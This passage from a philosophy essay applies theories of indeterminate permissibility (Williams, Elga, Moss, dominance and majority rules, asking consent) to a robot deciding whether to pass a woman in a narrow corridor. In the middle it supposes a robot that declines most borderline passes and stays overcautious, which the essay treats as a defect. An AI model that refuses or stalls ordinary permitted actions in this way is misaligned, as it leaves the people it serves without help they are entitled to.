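Williams reports a further puzzle from Elga. Alpha may invest now, reject now, or collect a few extra dollars and decide in five minutes. On either sharpening he should not delay, even though delaying looks plainly better because he gives up nothing and gains a little. Alpha knows that if he delays, he will choose at random with even odds. If he is Omega, delaying is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, less than the 100 he gets by investing now. If he isn't, it is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, less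 than the −90 he gets by rejecting now.

Williams agrees that this verdict is wrong and examines four ways to avoid it. One is for Alpha to decide at the start either to delay and then invest, or to delay and then reject. On either sharpening, one of these plans beats acting at once, but ordinary agents cannot plan for every possible turn of events. A second is for each sharpening to recommend a complete plan, while the agent commits to it only one step at a time. A third is for Alpha to calculate, on each sharpening, as though he were certain to follow that sharpening later, which Williams thinks looks ad hoc by itself.

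He is most attracted to the "mind-making" reply, though he doesn't want his account to depend on it. On this reply, an agent who acts on an indeterminate matter forms a new belief, arbitrarily but genuinely, and assumes that they will keep acting rationally. On the sharpening where Alpha is Omega, acting rationally later means investing, so the delay is worth 101. On the other sharpening, it means rejecting, so the delay is worth −89. Waiting is now the best choice on both sharpenings.

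Mind-making oddly implies that Alpha may choose at random but may not let a coin decide, even though the odds are the same. If the third option is to toss a coin, with the same few dollars as a reward, the values are again 56 and −94, but now both sharpenings do reject it. Williams finds this bias towards first-hand decisions intriguing and accepts it. It is hard to say what the difference would be for a robot, since a designer who implements Randomize will probably call a random-number generator, which looks like a coin toss.

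Other defenders of imprecise beliefs reply to Elga differently. Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas*, argues that decision theory for agents with imprecise beliefs should mirror the theory for people in moral dilemmas, and develops permissive norms for both. This makes it easier to excuse someone who resolves a dilemma one way and later, on reflection, the other way. It does much less to excuse the gardening robot, because whoever owns the hedge has certainly suffered a breach. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds an acceptable rule that passes Elga's original test, but offers a more elaborate sequence of choices that is harder to handle.

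A robot can keep several sharpenings without being incoherent, but if it may follow any of them, it has to remember which ones it has already used.

### Preferring what is clearly permitted

In his later paper Williams applies mind-making to morality. Suppose you may have promised at a party to vote for Mary. You remember exactly what you said, but the words were ambiguous and you were drunk enough that it is unclear whether you could promise anything. He holds that an act is "decision permissible" if it is not determinately wrong, so you may vote for Mary or not. A critic could condemn you only by taking a side on whether you promised. In 2014 Williams compared such acts to decriminalised ones, which carry no penalty whether or not they are still illegal.

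Immunity from neutral criticism offers little protection on the pavement. A woman who thinks the robot came too close is not neutral, and she may be owed an apology even though her reading of "intrude" is only one of several.

Williams adds that an agent should prefer a clearly right option to an unclear one, a preference that matters more for boundary rules. Suppose you have promised to bring someone a blue object and can take either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Both are decision permissible, since neither is determinately wrong, but you should obviously take the spoon. He argues that someone who resolves an unclear case by an arbitrary judgment could easily have gone the other way, so even if she acts rightly, her method is unreliable, like a faulty machine that sometimes makes good coffee. A moral agent avoids such methods when she can. If the only alternative to the fork were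 a red knife, she would take the fork, with some unease.

A robot with this preference would take a super-permitted option whenever it had one, take an indeterminate option only when it had none, and never choose a super-forbidden act while any other was open. It would follow the strict requirement whenever it could, but could still move when trapped. However, stopping well away from everybody is usually super-permitted, so the robot would decline most borderline passes and remain as overcautious as before.

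Critics have found a gap in the middle of this ordering. Suppose the corridor is slightly wider, so that the robot can also drive past the woman at 0.6 metres.

| Sharpening | Pass at 0.4 m, 2 s | Pass at 0.6 m, 2 s | Wait at 0.9 m, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| (0.8, 1) | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| (1.0, 3) | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
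| (1.2, 5) | permitted | permitted | forbidden |

All three options are indeterminate, so the rule would let the robot take any of them. But the wider pass dominates the closer one, meaning that it is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one, in this case (0.5, 1). The robot therefore has no reason to choose the closer pass. Rinard's view does no better, because it leaves open whether this plainly bad choice is permissible.

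One repair is to forbid dominated acts. Super-permitted acts are then acceptable, super-forbidden acts are not, and an indeterminate act is acceptable only if no other act dominates it. The preference for the spoon follows because a super-permitted act dominates any indeterminate one. In the corridor, the robot may wait or take the wider pass. This repair is easy to recommend because it needs no weights and no count of the sharpenings.

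A second repair, for people who want to allow hedging, adds up each act's value across all the sharpenings and picks the act with the highest total. Allowing every act that nothing dominates would be too generous, since such an act may gain two cents on one sharpening and lose fifty dollars on another. For the patient the totals are 20, 40 and 0, so this repair chooses the cheap treatment that Williams forbids. It requires a number for how bad each breach would be on each sharpening, and adding near copies of a sharpening can change the result.

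Choosing the act that the largest share of sharpenings permit does not require the numbers for seriousness. Williams thinks this is the most promising approach for those who believe in degrees of truth. It would select the wider pass, which three of the four sharpenings permit. He also notes that the equivalent rule for ordinary uncertainty, choosing the act most likely to be permitted, is known to fail. Suppose a doctor has one drug that is certain to relieve a patient and two others, one of which would cure him and the other kill him, but she doesn't know which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though it is certainly not the best of the three.

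### Asking the person

An agent can often avoid needing these rules by asking for permission. If the woman understands what the robot proposes and says yes, the pass becomes super-permitted. The question should be specific, because "May I pass close to you now?" leaves less doubt about what she is agreeing to than "Is this all right?"

Asking is also an act, so the robot has to test it first. If it stops 1.5 metres away, outside every radius on the list, it can ask for as long as it likes without breaking the rule on personal space. In the corridor it is 0.9 metres from the woman, where the sharpening (1.0, 3) allows it only three seconds. Asking is super-permitted there if the robot finishes within that time.

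If she doesn't answer, the robot is worse off for having waited. Two of the four sharpenings would have permitted it to drive past at once, at 0.4 metres. After a three-second wait, the same two-second pass brings its time within a metre to five seconds, which only (1.2, 5) permits, with no time to spare.

Asking permission can cross other boundaries. A robot that rings a doorbell at four in the morning to ask whether it may leave a parcel wakes the household. If every robot that passes the flower stall asks the seller's permission, she has to answer 480 times a day, which is worse than being passed. Asking her once for the whole day would be better. Repeated asking can also pressure someone into agreeing, as it did the patient who gave in at his third appointment. So the designer should put a few ways of asking on the list of clearly permitted acts and limit how often the robot may use them.

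If the woman refuses, the verdict stays the same on every sharpening, because the rule forbids crossing without consent and she had not consented before the robot asked. A borderline pass therefore remains indeterminate. The designer can add a rule that a refusal forbids any indeterminate act. This gives the woman a say in cases that the meaning of "intrude" does not settle, without letting her forbid acts that are super-permitted.

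That policy seems better than either default because it bases the decision on what this person minds. It still fails when the person is asleep, does not hear, or is a small child. In a crowd, one person's consent does not cover the others. Because silence is not consent, the robot also needs a fallback action that its designer has chosen in advance.

In the corridor, the robot's fallback could be to wait. Waiting beyond three seconds is indeterminate, so checking the sharpenings gives no reason to prefer it to driving past. The reason to wait is that the woman can still go indoors or wave the robot on, whereas the robot cannot undo squeezing past her. The fallback also needs a time limit, after which the robot calls a human operator, so that it doesn't trap her in the corridor.
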